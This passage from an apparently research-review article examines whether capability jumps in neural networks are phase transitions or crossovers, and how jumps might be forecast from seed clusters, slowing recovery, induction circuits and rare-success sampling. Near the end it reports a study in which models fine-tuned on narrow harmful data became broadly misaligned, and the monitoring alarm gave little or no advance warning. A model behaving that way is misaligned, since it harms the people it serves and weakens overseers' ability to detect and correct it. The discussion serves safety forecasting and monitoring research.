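As the addition networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at one size. Over the same range of sizes, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. A jump in the most common score can therefore mark the size at which success becomes more likely than failure, even if many smaller networks also succeeded.

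The two clusters appeared abruptly. A high-scoring group formed when the addition networks reached two heads per layer or three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. The evidence for a minimum is clearer in counting, where one-layer networks were almost perfect at the trained length but failed at twice that length, whatever their width.

The abruptness is hard to judge because size changes in coarse steps. Layers can only be added whole, and going from one head to two doubles the width. The exact minimum depth is also uncertain, because an appendix lists two layers among the depths with the clearest clusters for addition. Even 200 failures in 200 runs don't prove that success is impossible. If each run had a 1% chance of success, all 200 would fail about 13% of the time.

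As the networks got wider, they got worse at counting and then better. Among runs with more than 50% accuracy, the average score rose throughout, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs passed 50%. This is another way to get a U-shaped curve, besides mixing easy and hard questions as described in the previous section.

Some of the rise in success with size may come from tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that small language models are much more sensitive than larger ones to settings such as the learning rate. In a random search, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Zhao and colleagues used one learning rate for all sizes on each of these two tasks, so better settings for the small networks might raise their success rate.

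### Clusters in a pretrained language model

Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive for most researchers, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing Qwen2.5 models instead. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In the main experiments, they repeated this with 80 random replacements per setting.

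With 5% MMLU text, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 versions scored around or above the guessing level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also split into two groups, but at smaller shares of MMLU text, where the researchers ran 20 seeds per setting. At 10%, it had only the higher group.

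Much of this split reflects whether the models answered in the required format. Choosing at random among the permitted options would give 25%, so a model that scores near zero is mostly not answering with one of them. The runs in the high group had relearned the format, and some had also recovered some knowledge. The comparison between sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller model trained for two passes through the data and the larger one for five. All the runs started from the same pretrained lower layers, so they probably varied less than fully independent runs would.

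The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model at 10% MMLU text, the distribution of this loss had more than one peak, and a standard test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001. At 5%, clusters among low-scoring models were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. By contrast, the distribution of the models' ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had one smooth peak.

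The researchers found similar clusters in small transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. Moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front turns "The dog that doesn't bark does bite" into the correct question, "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?" A network that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?" The question examples in training fitted both rules, while other sentences in the data favoured one or the other.

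When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks formed one cluster at about 70% accuracy. Six-layer networks were more clearly divided. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

### Random times of emergence

Fully independent runs of language models show a similar pattern. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the ten Pythia runs at each of the five sizes. Their main task gave the model a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. They counted the ability as present when the model assigned the correct token the highest probability.

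Some of the smaller models never passed, while all ten runs passed at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The models that passed did so at different points in training, and the larger ones passed earlier on average. Ten successes out of ten don't show that success is certain, because ten runs with a 75% chance each would all succeed about 6% of the time.

Another task was to work out who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the likely next word is "Anna". Baherwani and colleagues report that models trained from most seeds often lack this ability even at about 124 million parameters. A model size that reliably produces one simple ability may therefore not reliably produce another.

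They describe the differences between runs as depending on initialization, but van der Wal and colleagues changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Within a run, the probability of the correct token also rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that passed into the one before it, leaving the other weights unchanged. Patterns from 16 heads were enough to give the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. One of these heads attended to the previous token and another copied a token from earlier in the text, as in the induction mechanism described above.

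This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but the method favours a positive result because the researchers chose the 16 heads by how much each one raised the probability of the correct token on the same prompt. When they repeated the selection on other prompts for the 410-million-parameter models, the chosen sets overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance, so the prompts seem to rely on some of the same heads, but not all. The ability also appeared at different times for different prompts on the same task, so the times from the main experiment may not apply to the whole task.

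### Why two clusters do not establish a first-order transition

At a first-order transition, two phases coexist, so it is tempting to treat a group of failed runs and a group of successful ones as phases. A simple example shows why this is premature. Suppose every run scores either 0 or 1, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as model size doubles five times:

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Chance of success | Mean score | Median score | Variance |
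|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 75% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 |

The mean rises smoothly, but the median jumps from 0 to 1 when the chance of success passes one half. With one run per size, about 46% of the curves would show a single clean jump, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Most of the others would go up and down.

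If *p* is the chance of success, the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The susceptibility is this variance times the system size N, so it is at most N/4. Bialas, Bogacz and colleagues use the same limit in *Finite size scaling of the balls in boxes model* and show that a first-order transition makes the susceptibility grow as fast as the limit allows.

For a pass-or-fail score, however, the peak reaches N/4 whenever *p* passes through one half, even if *p* changes very slowly. If researchers instead multiply the variance by a fixed number of seeds, as Bi and colleagues did for their unbounded order parameter, the peak is the same at every size. Neither result would distinguish a transition from a crossover. A Binder cumulant would not distinguish them either, because all the moments of such a score depend only on *p*.

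The range of the control parameter over which both outcomes occur can distinguish them, because at a first-order transition it shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A histogram alone can wrongly suggest a first-order transition, even in a large magnet. *Phase transitions in the frustrated Ising model on the square lattice* cites a continuous transition whose two-peaked energy histogram disappeared only on grids about 2,000 sites wide.

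A narrowing range would be evidence of a transition, but not necessarily a first-order one. In *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition*, Bollobás, Borgs and colleagues (1999) studied whether random lists of conditions, each involving two of *n* true-or-false variables, can be satisfied. The chance that a list has a solution falls from near 1 to near 0 around one condition per variable. The range over which it falls narrows as n^(−1/3), so it is a tenth as wide with a thousand times as many variables. Yet they proved that the transition is continuous. Their order parameter, based on how many truth values are ruled out by solvable parts of the list, grows from zero without a jump.

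Detecting such narrowing can require comparing widely different sizes. *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008) describes problems in which the range cannot shrink faster than N^(−1/2) as the size N grows, because the number of conditions that don't affect the answer varies randomly. Halving the range would then require at least quadrupling the size.

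### A lottery that produces clusters without a transition

Larger networks may also succeed more often because each neuron has an independent chance of starting with weights from which training can find the relevant inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) gives a lower bound on this chance. If *k* of *n* inputs matter and each neuron starts with connections to *s* of the *n* inputs, the chance is at least (s/2n)^k. For three relevant inputs out of 100, with 20 connections per neuron, the bound is one in 1,000.

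If that were the exact chance and one good neuron were enough, a network with about 105 neurons would succeed 10% of the time, and one with about 2,300, or 22 times as many, would succeed 90% of the time. A harder task with a smaller chance per neuron would need more neurons, but the range from 10% to 90% would still be 22-fold. This lottery therefore produces two clusters of runs even though the change with network size is only a crossover.

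If the network needed ten good neurons at once, the rise would take only a 2.3-fold increase in width, or about a 1.3-fold increase if it needed 100. The range of widths would therefore narrow if larger tasks required more good neurons. Experimenters could check this by enlarging a task and measuring the success rate at many widths.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that attention heads search for useful patterns in a similar way, each independently of the others. On their artificial tasks, models with more heads reached a lower final loss. Adding a bias toward the correct attention pattern removed the long plateau in the loss, which supports the idea that finding the pattern takes most of the time.

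Chance can also affect when a model acquires an ability during training. If the ability appears at random with average waiting time τ, the share of runs that have it after time T is 1 − exp(−T/τ). This share rises from 10% to 90% as T/τ grows 22-fold. A model that lacks the ability at the end of a run may therefore still have the capacity to learn it.

### Which experiments test for narrowing

Zhao and colleagues do not test whether the range narrows. In their counting and addition experiments, width or depth is both the control parameter and the size. Their language-model experiment comes closer because it varies the share of MMLU text at two model sizes. The smaller model mostly fails at 5% and consistently succeeds above 20%, but the researchers do not measure the larger model's range. Even with both ranges, two sizes would be too few to show whether the range keeps shrinking.

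The grammar experiment also has two separate variables, depth and the share of sentences that favour the correct rule. Both rules appear among the seeds at shares of 10%, 90% and 100%, which is a very wide range for coexistence. The clearer split in deeper networks resembles the deepening valley at a first-order transition, but to test this, the researchers would need to map the range of shares at which both rules appear at several depths.

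Baherwani and colleagues do not test for narrowing in the Pythia models either. They could compare the spread of emergence times, relative to their average, across the five sizes, much as Wiseman and Domany did with transition temperatures. With ten seeds, though, each estimate of the spread would be uncertain by roughly a quarter, so they could detect only a large change.

They do enlarge one artificial task, in which the network predicts how a row of cells changes over time. With longer rows, the loss stays flat for longer and then drops more abruptly. But they average over only three seeds and measure the length of the plateau, not the width of the drop.

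Bi and colleagues tested for narrowing and found a change that sharpens as the modulus increases, but their histograms have only one peak. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters but did not measure narrowing. Nobody has yet reported both narrowing and two clusters in one experiment on a trained network.

### Consequences for the debate over jumps

These results weaken the view that an ability becomes available at the size where a published curve jumps. Some smaller models may already have the ability, and the jump could appear at a different size with another seed. The results are still consistent with a minimum capacity below which no run succeeds, because none of the one-layer networks extended their counting to longer sequences. But that minimum may be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

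Repeated runs also weaken the view that jumps are measurement artefacts. Zhao and colleagues scored each addition problem by the loss on its worst digit, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters. This score emphasizes rare errors by design, but it has no pass mark that could divide similar networks into successes and failures. The Pythia runs are further evidence, because the probability of the correct token rose sharply within individual runs.

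The evidence is weaker for complex abilities. The Qwen clusters largely reflect whether a model relearned an answer format, and the Pythia results come only from simple tasks and models below a billion parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 runs by another team, but that team did not release the checkpoints. Outside researchers therefore cannot use them to check whether the seeds also split into two groups on an ability such as multi-step reasoning.

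## Attempts to see a jump coming

Runs with identical settings can acquire an ability at different times, so a forecast has to apply to one particular run. It should predict when the ability will appear, without predicting one in runs where it never does. In physics, a system near a continuous transition recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so slowing recovery is one sign to look for. Most researchers have instead looked for some part of the underlying mechanism that forms before the ability appears.

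### Do networks slow down before a jump?

Very small networks show critical slowing down when an experimenter moves them toward a threshold. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied training objectives that penalize shortcuts, which are clues that work only under some training conditions. The control parameter is the strength of the penalty, and the order parameter is the weight the network gives to the shortcut. Some penalties reduce this weight continuously to zero at a critical strength, while others shrink it gradually but never remove it.

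They started each network at equilibrium, where training no longer changes it, and pushed its parameters slightly in the direction that recovers most slowly. Then they counted how many steps gradient descent took to remove 90% of the disturbance. This should take about ln(10)/(ηκ) steps, where η is the learning rate and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. At the critical strength, κ falls to zero, so the recovery time diverges. With their learning rate of 0.03, reducing κ from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens recovery from about 770 steps to about 7,700.

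In the simplest model, the measured times for eight objectives were within 0.6% of the prediction. A network with eight inputs and one hidden unit showed the same divergence. Penalties that only shrink the shortcut produced no divergence, as expected for a crossover.

An ordinary training run is harder to test, because the parameters keep changing and the network has no resting state to return to. A researcher could instead disturb a copy of the network at successive checkpoints and measure how long the copy stays different from the original. This might not work, since tiny changes early in training can grow instead of fading. Nobody seems to have published the results of running such a test before a jump in capability.

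Slowing can also appear when network size is the control parameter. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports how long networks of different widths took to reach a given loss on a set of 100 chorales. As the width decreased, the inverse of the training time fell almost linearly, and extrapolating this trend gave zero at a critical width. The slowing occurs in networks slightly wider than the critical width, and narrower ones never reach that loss. A developer who builds larger and larger networks approaches the critical width from below and so would not see the slowing on the way.

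### Plateaus and barriers

A long flat stretch in the loss is not evidence of critical slowing down, because training often begins where both the useful weights and the gradient are tiny. If a useful component starts at size *a* and grows by a fraction *s* of itself at each step, it reaches a size of about 1 after ln(1/a)/s steps. With *a* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.01, that takes about 690 steps, and the loss barely changes for most of them even though the network is not near any threshold.

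A small push would distinguish an approaching continuous transition from a flat region. Near a continuous transition, the push fades, and it fades more slowly the closer the transition is. In a flat region, a push in the useful direction grows and makes the jump happen sooner.

Attention can produce such a plateau. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an analysis by Zucchet and colleagues in which attention sharpens only after other weights have begun to align with the target, but those weights learn slowly until attention sharpens. The loss therefore stays flat and then drops. If the relevant token appears B times in the text instead of once, the plateau is B times shorter.

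A flat region and a critical point can also occur together. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, analysed a simple classifier trained on *N* examples with *d* noisy inputs each. The classifier eventually generalizes perfectly if *d/N* is below one half and overfits permanently if it is above. Just below one half, almost flat directions in the loss keep the classifier near the overfitted solution, and the delay before it generalizes grows without limit as *d/N* approaches one half. Detecting this divergence requires comparing runs with different ratios, because a single run shows only a long delay.

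A network could also be stuck behind a barrier, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's account of grokking. Smaller batches would then shorten the delay before the jump. Halving the learning rate would double the logarithm of the delay, whereas in a flat region it would only double the delay. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest testing their account by varying the learning rate, batch size and depth in existing grokking experiments.

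Growing fluctuations are not a reliable warning either. In one grokking experiment described earlier, the variance of the weight norm peaked before accuracy rose fastest. But *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025), which tracks individual problems as a language model learns to solve them, reports that the variance in solution length peaked while accuracy was rising. One would expect this if the variance comes from a mixture of successful and failed attempts, because the mixture exists only while the model is learning the problem.

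### Slowing in generated text

The best evidence of critical slowing down in a language model concerns the text it writes rather than how it learns. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to generate 10,000 texts at each of many sampling temperatures. They labelled every word by its part of speech and treated text length, N, as the system size.

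Multiplying the variance in the share of proper nouns by N gives the equivalent of a physicist's susceptibility. This quantity grew in proportion to N at temperatures below about 1, but levelled off as N increased at higher temperatures. Near 1, the share of proper nouns also took longer to reach a steady value over the course of the text, an effect physicists call critical slowing down.

This is a proper finite-size test, with a control parameter, the sampling temperature, that is separate from the size. But the model's weights stay the same, and the temperature only changes how the model chooses among next words whose probabilities it has already learned. The model repeats itself at low temperatures and writes nonsense at high ones. "Time" in this experiment is the position in the text, so the slowing can't show whether further training or a larger model would bring a new ability.

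Nakaishi and colleagues also examined training checkpoints. The transition was absent at first and appeared at about step 128 of 143,000. They measured slowing in the text each checkpoint produced, so this result does not show that training itself slowed down before the transition appeared.

### Hidden progress

Researchers have had more success with signs of progress that don't appear in test scores. Barak and colleagues (2022) studied parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of *k* particular bits are 1. Any smaller set of those bits gives no information about the answer, so accuracy stays at chance until the network has found them all. Yet *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) explains that, with large enough batches, training steadily amplifies a weak signal from the right bits while accuracy is still flat.

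Nanda and colleagues (2023) did similar work on grokking, analysing the trigonometric algorithm that a network learns for modular addition. Zhao notes that researchers can track the parts of this algorithm, as frequencies in the network, before test accuracy rises. But they need to know the finished algorithm to build such a measure, and they usually learn it by analysing a network that has already made the jump.

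Other signals do not require this knowledge. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained a network on one batch of data and then another, repeated this in the opposite order, and compared the resulting parameters. If the loss surface has no curvature, the order makes no difference. Xu uses the term "commutator defect" for the size of the difference between the two results, corrected for the size of the gradients.

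The defect rose before generalization in all 15 networks that grokked a task about nested brackets and in 11 of the 12 that grokked a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Artificially increasing the defect made the networks grok about 50% sooner on the first task and 32% sooner on the second, so the defect probably contributes to grokking.

But the defect is a poor guide to when the jump will come. At slow learning rates, it rose only 3% to 10% of the way to grokking. Xu's fitted formula for the command task gives a lead of 0.149 × t^1.18 steps, where *t* is the number of steps before grokking. Above about 39,000 steps, the lead would be longer than *t* itself, so the formula must fail for slow runs, the slowest of which took about 115,000 steps. A second signal, the share of the weights' movement that lies along one direction, changed before grokking on the bracket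 task but after it on the command task.

Other internal measures have similar limits. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes that networks grok after their activations concentrate in fewer directions, but the threshold differs between tasks, so researchers have to measure it for each one. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and six models with up to 151 million parameters. It reports no detectable precursor for easy tasks, because the models learned them while the internal change was still under way. For harder tasks, a task-specific measure showed whether an ability was coming, but not which would come first.

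The training loss can be used to predict some sudden events. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, used the recent roughness of the loss to predict loss spikes while a transformer learned modular addition. Their rule predicted all 23 spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. A spike is a disturbance in training, not a new ability, but forecasts of new abilities would also need to be scored on correct predictions and false alarms.

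### Forecasting induction in individual runs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied that standard to induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Induction depends on an earlier circuit, a head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. He raised an alarm when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

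The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the networks acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time it took to acquire induction. Howe also tried a threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to give it the best chance. It had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the jump as it happened.

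Howe then used half of the runs to set a 300-step window for when induction would arrive, and it arrived within that window in all 15 of the other runs. This is much better than always predicting the average time, because arrival times were spread over 1,750 steps. The rule, fixed in advance, was also right for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

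To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn induction, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then built a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition, so the early circuit was useful whether or not a network could learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked.

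Howe repaired the alarm by requiring a slight early improvement in copying at the same time as the circuit. The new alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn induction, it perfectly predicted the order in which they learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, it gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls this certified, but an alarm with a 9% false-alarm rate would still give none in 33 runs about one time in twenty.

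It is also unclear which half of the combined alarm indicates when induction will arrive. In the original language, the early improvement in copying was almost uncorrelated with when induction arrived. In the trap language, the circuit forms early for other reasons, so the timing probably comes mostly from the copying. The copying signal may therefore be essential in the trap language even though it is useless in the original one.

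The lead did not stay fixed at 975 steps when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate lengthened the gap between the alarm and the event by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size lengthened it by a factor of 2.35. Neither result fits the idea that random noise eventually carries the network over a barrier, because smaller batches should then shorten the gap, and halving the learning rate should lengthen it far more than it did.

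A ratio worked better than a fixed lead. Across 80 runs, the median alarm came 84.3% of the way to the event, so induction should arrive at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe tested a range of 1.11 to 1.36 on five runs at a new learning rate, and induction fell within it in all five. But the range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps, which is more than four times the original window and most of the spread between seeds.

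The early circuit also appeared before induction in public language models. After 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia models had a well-developed early circuit but no induction, which had appeared by the next public checkpoint. An OLMo-2 model from the Allen Institute for AI had the early circuit but no induction after 1 billion tokens. Its next checkpoint in the comparison came at 21 billion tokens, so it is unknown how long the circuit preceded induction.

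Howe also tried to forecast grokking, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. In some arithmetic runs, the right internal structure formed but the network never generalized. These runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before their jumps, and no alarm could separate the two groups with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. This is a serious problem for hidden progress measures, which researchers have mostly tested on networks that eventually jumped.

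### Dong's theory of circuit formation

Dong offers an explanation for why the early circuit gives any warning. The theory compares an ability to a crystal forming in a cooled liquid, where small clusters dissolve and only a large enough one survives. A circuit has several necessary parts, and the missing ones must all line up in the same random attempt. Having all but one of them brings no benefit. The rate at which circuits form is

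J = N × ν × σ(c) × exp(−βK) − D.

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, ν is the frequency of attempts, and K is the number of missing parts. β sets the penalty for each missing part, and D is the rate at which circuits fall apart. The factor σ(c) depends on *c*, the concentration of relevant text in the training data, and is zero below a minimum concentration.

Dong tested the role of missing parts on a parity task, where no subset of the parts helps. The wait was about as long for networks that already had some of the parts as for smaller circuits with the same number missing. With three missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. All three estimates, though, are compatible with waits from about 1,300 to 8,000 steps.

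Dong removed one part at a time from finished circuits for seven abilities in Pythia models. A median of 17% of the ability remained, compared with the 50% to 83% expected if each part contributed separately. This shows that the finished circuits need all their parts, but the parts could still have formed at different times.

Dong withdrew some of the other evidence for exponential waiting times. In a task that involved adding several earlier tokens, networks that had to add three or more found a shortcut that needs only two parts, so their waiting times did not show how long the intended circuit takes to learn.

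The theory predicts a fixed ratio between the time the early circuit appears and the time induction appears, so the first can be used to forecast the second. Dong estimated the ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models and then applied it to six others. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured time, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244. Howe found a similar ratio of 1.19, although Howe and Dong used different thresholds.

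The test on Pythia is weaker than it looks. Howe found that all five Pythia models in the comparison acquired induction at about the same point, 2.1 billion tokens into training, so predicting the average time from earlier Pythia models might do almost as well. The measured times also depend on interpolation, because each public checkpoint at that stage comes after about twice as many tokens as the one before. The match with OLMo-1B is more impressive, but it involves only one model.

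A stable ratio is also not strong evidence for the rate law. The fitted β of about 0.23 means each extra part multiplies the waiting time by only about 1.26, compared with at least 11 in the parity task. Dong acknowledges that an exponential, a power law and a straight line fit the direct measurements on circuits with two to four parts about equally well.

Dong presents the forecasts as a counterexample to the claim by Lavie and colleagues that learning to copy is inherently unpredictable. But Lavie and colleagues studied how a head learns to attend to the previous token, and Dong and Howe use this early circuit as their warning sign. Their forecasts show that the circuit can be used to predict induction, but not that the appearance of the circuit itself can be predicted.

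Dong also found a change that the validation loss, measured on text held out from training, did not reveal. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on ordinary text and varied when to add passages with repeated tokens, which the model needs to learn induction. With no delay, the model learned induction in about 500 steps. With a delay of 600 or 1,200 steps, it took about 1,100. With a delay of 3,600 steps, it did not learn induction within another 4,400 steps.

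The validation loss fell smoothly throughout, even as the model lost its capacity to learn the skill, so a forecaster watching only the loss would not have known that the ability had become unreachable with that training mix. Attention heads had become fixed on other patterns, and resetting the attention weights restored the capacity in all five attempts.

### Forecasts across model sizes

A forecaster can watch a network change during a training run, but before a larger model is trained, researchers have to look for traces of the ability in smaller ones. One approach is to measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues (2023) developed a score called PassUntil, which is calculated by sampling a model's answers to a problem until one is correct. If this takes 10,000 attempts on average, the success rate is 0.01%.

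Suppose the logarithm of the success rate halves each time the model doubles in size. Success rates would then go from 0.01% to 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. On a test with 100 problems, the smallest model would probably solve none and the next perhaps one, and then scores would appear to jump. With enough samples, researchers could predict the larger models' success rates from the two smallest models. But getting ten successes at a rate of 0.01% takes about 100,000 samples, and the estimated rate would still have an error of about 30%.

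According to Berti and colleagues, Hu and colleagues used such measurements to derive a scaling law for individual tasks, but only with models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The method requires automatic checking of huge numbers of answers, and it depends on small and large models solving the task in the same way. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that some abilities appear when a specialized circuit becomes active at a certain size. If so, success rates from smaller models without that circuit would be a poor guide to how larger models perform.

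Multiple-choice tests pose a different difficulty, because repeated sampling cannot remove the score that comes from guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that accuracy on these tests also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer. This weakens the link between scale and accuracy, and forecasters have to predict those probabilities too.

Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, training them further on examples of it, and the ability to do the task then appeared at a smaller scale. They used the size of this shift to estimate the scale at which a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. On benchmarks with known jumps, this method predicted them at up to about four times the scale of the models they had tested.

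If scale means training compute, a fourfold increase only about doubles the number of parameters when the data grow in proportion. GPT-3's two largest models differ by a factor of 13 in parameters. Pretraining data also matter. Of two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, the one trained on better data acquired abilities earlier. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the small model already has or teaches it something new. If it teaches something new, the larger model might not acquire the ability at the predicted scale.

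A third approach first predicts a larger model's loss and then predicts its scores from the loss. Berti and colleagues describe one such method, FLP, which had errors of about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter model. Predicting scores from loss can fail badly when the training data change. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 2 on Basque text, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on Basque, but the mixed version gained eight points on a benchmark between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain.

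A more specific test showed the difference earlier. The version without English lost almost all of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt within the first 2,000 steps, before the gap in benchmark scores was clear. As with induction, it helped to measure something the later ability depends on.

Forecasts fitted to past results have a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the scores of many language models, and its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in held-out scores. The predictions were worse for unfamiliar combinations of models and tasks, and for abilities that appear in jumps. A more recent method, from the work on U-shaped scaling, fits separate curves to easy and hard questions. It predicted jumps better than a single S-shaped curve, but it needs existing results to sort the questions by difficulty.

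### When nobody knows the mechanism

The best forecasts, by Howe and Dong, concern an ability that the researchers chose in advance and whose mechanism they already understood. The models are also small, with two layers in Howe's networks and about a billion parameters in Dong's largest models. Howe acknowledges that nobody knows an early circuit to watch for in most abilities that would worry a developer. A company that trains one large model also has no set of blocked runs on which to measure false alarms.

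Signals that do not depend on a known mechanism have done worse. In the grokking experiments, Howe found one that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms in new runs, and it was responding mainly to changes Howe had made to the training procedure.

Li and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. As training went on, different examples took more similar routes, and this similarity had a correlation of more than 0.97 with test accuracy. But a high correlation does not guarantee any lead time, since Howe's loss threshold had a correlation of 0.977 and gave almost no warning.

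*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured how early an alarm could warn that a model fine-tuned on narrow, harmful data was starting to misbehave broadly. The alarm never went off in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. But in the runs where both the alarm and the misbehaviour occurred, the alarm came early in 4 cases, at the same time in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead was zero steps.

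## What each answer would mean for warning of dangerous capabilities

How much warning a developer can get depends partly on the kind of change behind a new ability. Lavie and colleagues worry that if abilities arrive without warning, a model could move into a higher risk class before anyone can prepare. That could happen at a first-order transition, or during a smooth rise if the tests are too small to detect the early part.

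| Kind of change | What could show beforehand | What to measure | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous transition | Growing differences between runs, slower recovery from disturbances | Many runs or disturbed copies at several values of the control parameter | Well before the threshold, if the steps between models are small |
| First-order transition | Possibly nothing | Whether a network put into the better state stays there | No lead time for the jump itself |
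| Crossover | Rare successes that become more common | Success rates far below 1% | Depends on the number of trials and the width of the rise |
| None of these | Part of the mechanism, if someone knows it | An internal signal specific to the ability | About 15% of the time to the event, in Howe's small networks |

### Warning before a transition

A continuous transition would be the most helpful case. In the simplest theory, recovery time is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold, so a forecaster can estimate the threshold before anyone has seen the ability itself. Suppose a network takes 200 steps to recover from a small push when the control parameter is 1, and 400 steps when it is 1.5. The inverse of the recovery time has halved, and a straight line through the two values reaches zero at 2, which is the estimated threshold.

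This works only if the control parameter is raised in small increments. A developer who quadruples it from 0.6 to 2.4 passes the threshold in a single increment. At 0.6 the recovery time would be 143 steps, compared with 100 at zero, and that difference is unlikely to alarm anyone.

The push also has to point in roughly the right direction. In a network with 7 billion parameters, a random push has only about 1/84,000 of its length along any one direction, so it would mostly miss the direction in which recovery is slowing down. Researchers developed these methods for much simpler systems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Network Resilience*, note that for about fifty years, work on tipping points dealt almost entirely with systems of a few variables. Measuring differences between seeds avoids choosing a direction but takes many full training runs.

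A first-order transition may give no such sign. If its timing is random, as in the magnet, a long wait doesn't make the jump more likely to come soon.

An ability can also stay latent past its threshold, as perfect generalization does in the binary perceptron when message passing gets stuck. A better training method could later bring it out without more data or a bigger network. A developer could look for such a state by fine-tuning a copy until it has the ability, then returning it to ordinary training. If the ability persists, the better state may be stable, or the network may just be slow to forget. The test wouldn't show when the jump will happen.

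If an ability fits none of these categories, no theory supports using the general signals to predict it. Warning could then come only from precursors specific to that ability, such as the early circuit that forms before induction.

### How many trials it takes to see a rare success

A crossover has no hidden threshold, so a developer can extrapolate from weaker models if those models sometimes succeed. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. At 95% confidence, a test with no successes in 100 trials therefore can't rule out a success rate of up to about 3%, and one with no successes in 10,000 trials can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.03%.

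These limits determine how much warning a smooth rise gives. Suppose the success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of training compute. The lead below is the ratio of the compute at which the model succeeds 10% of the time to the compute at which a test has a 95% chance of finding at least one success.

| Growth in compute from 10% to 90% success | Lead with 100 trials | Lead with 10,000 trials |
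|---|---|---|
| 81-fold | 3.6-fold | 370-fold |
| 9-fold | 1.9-fold | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 4.4-fold |

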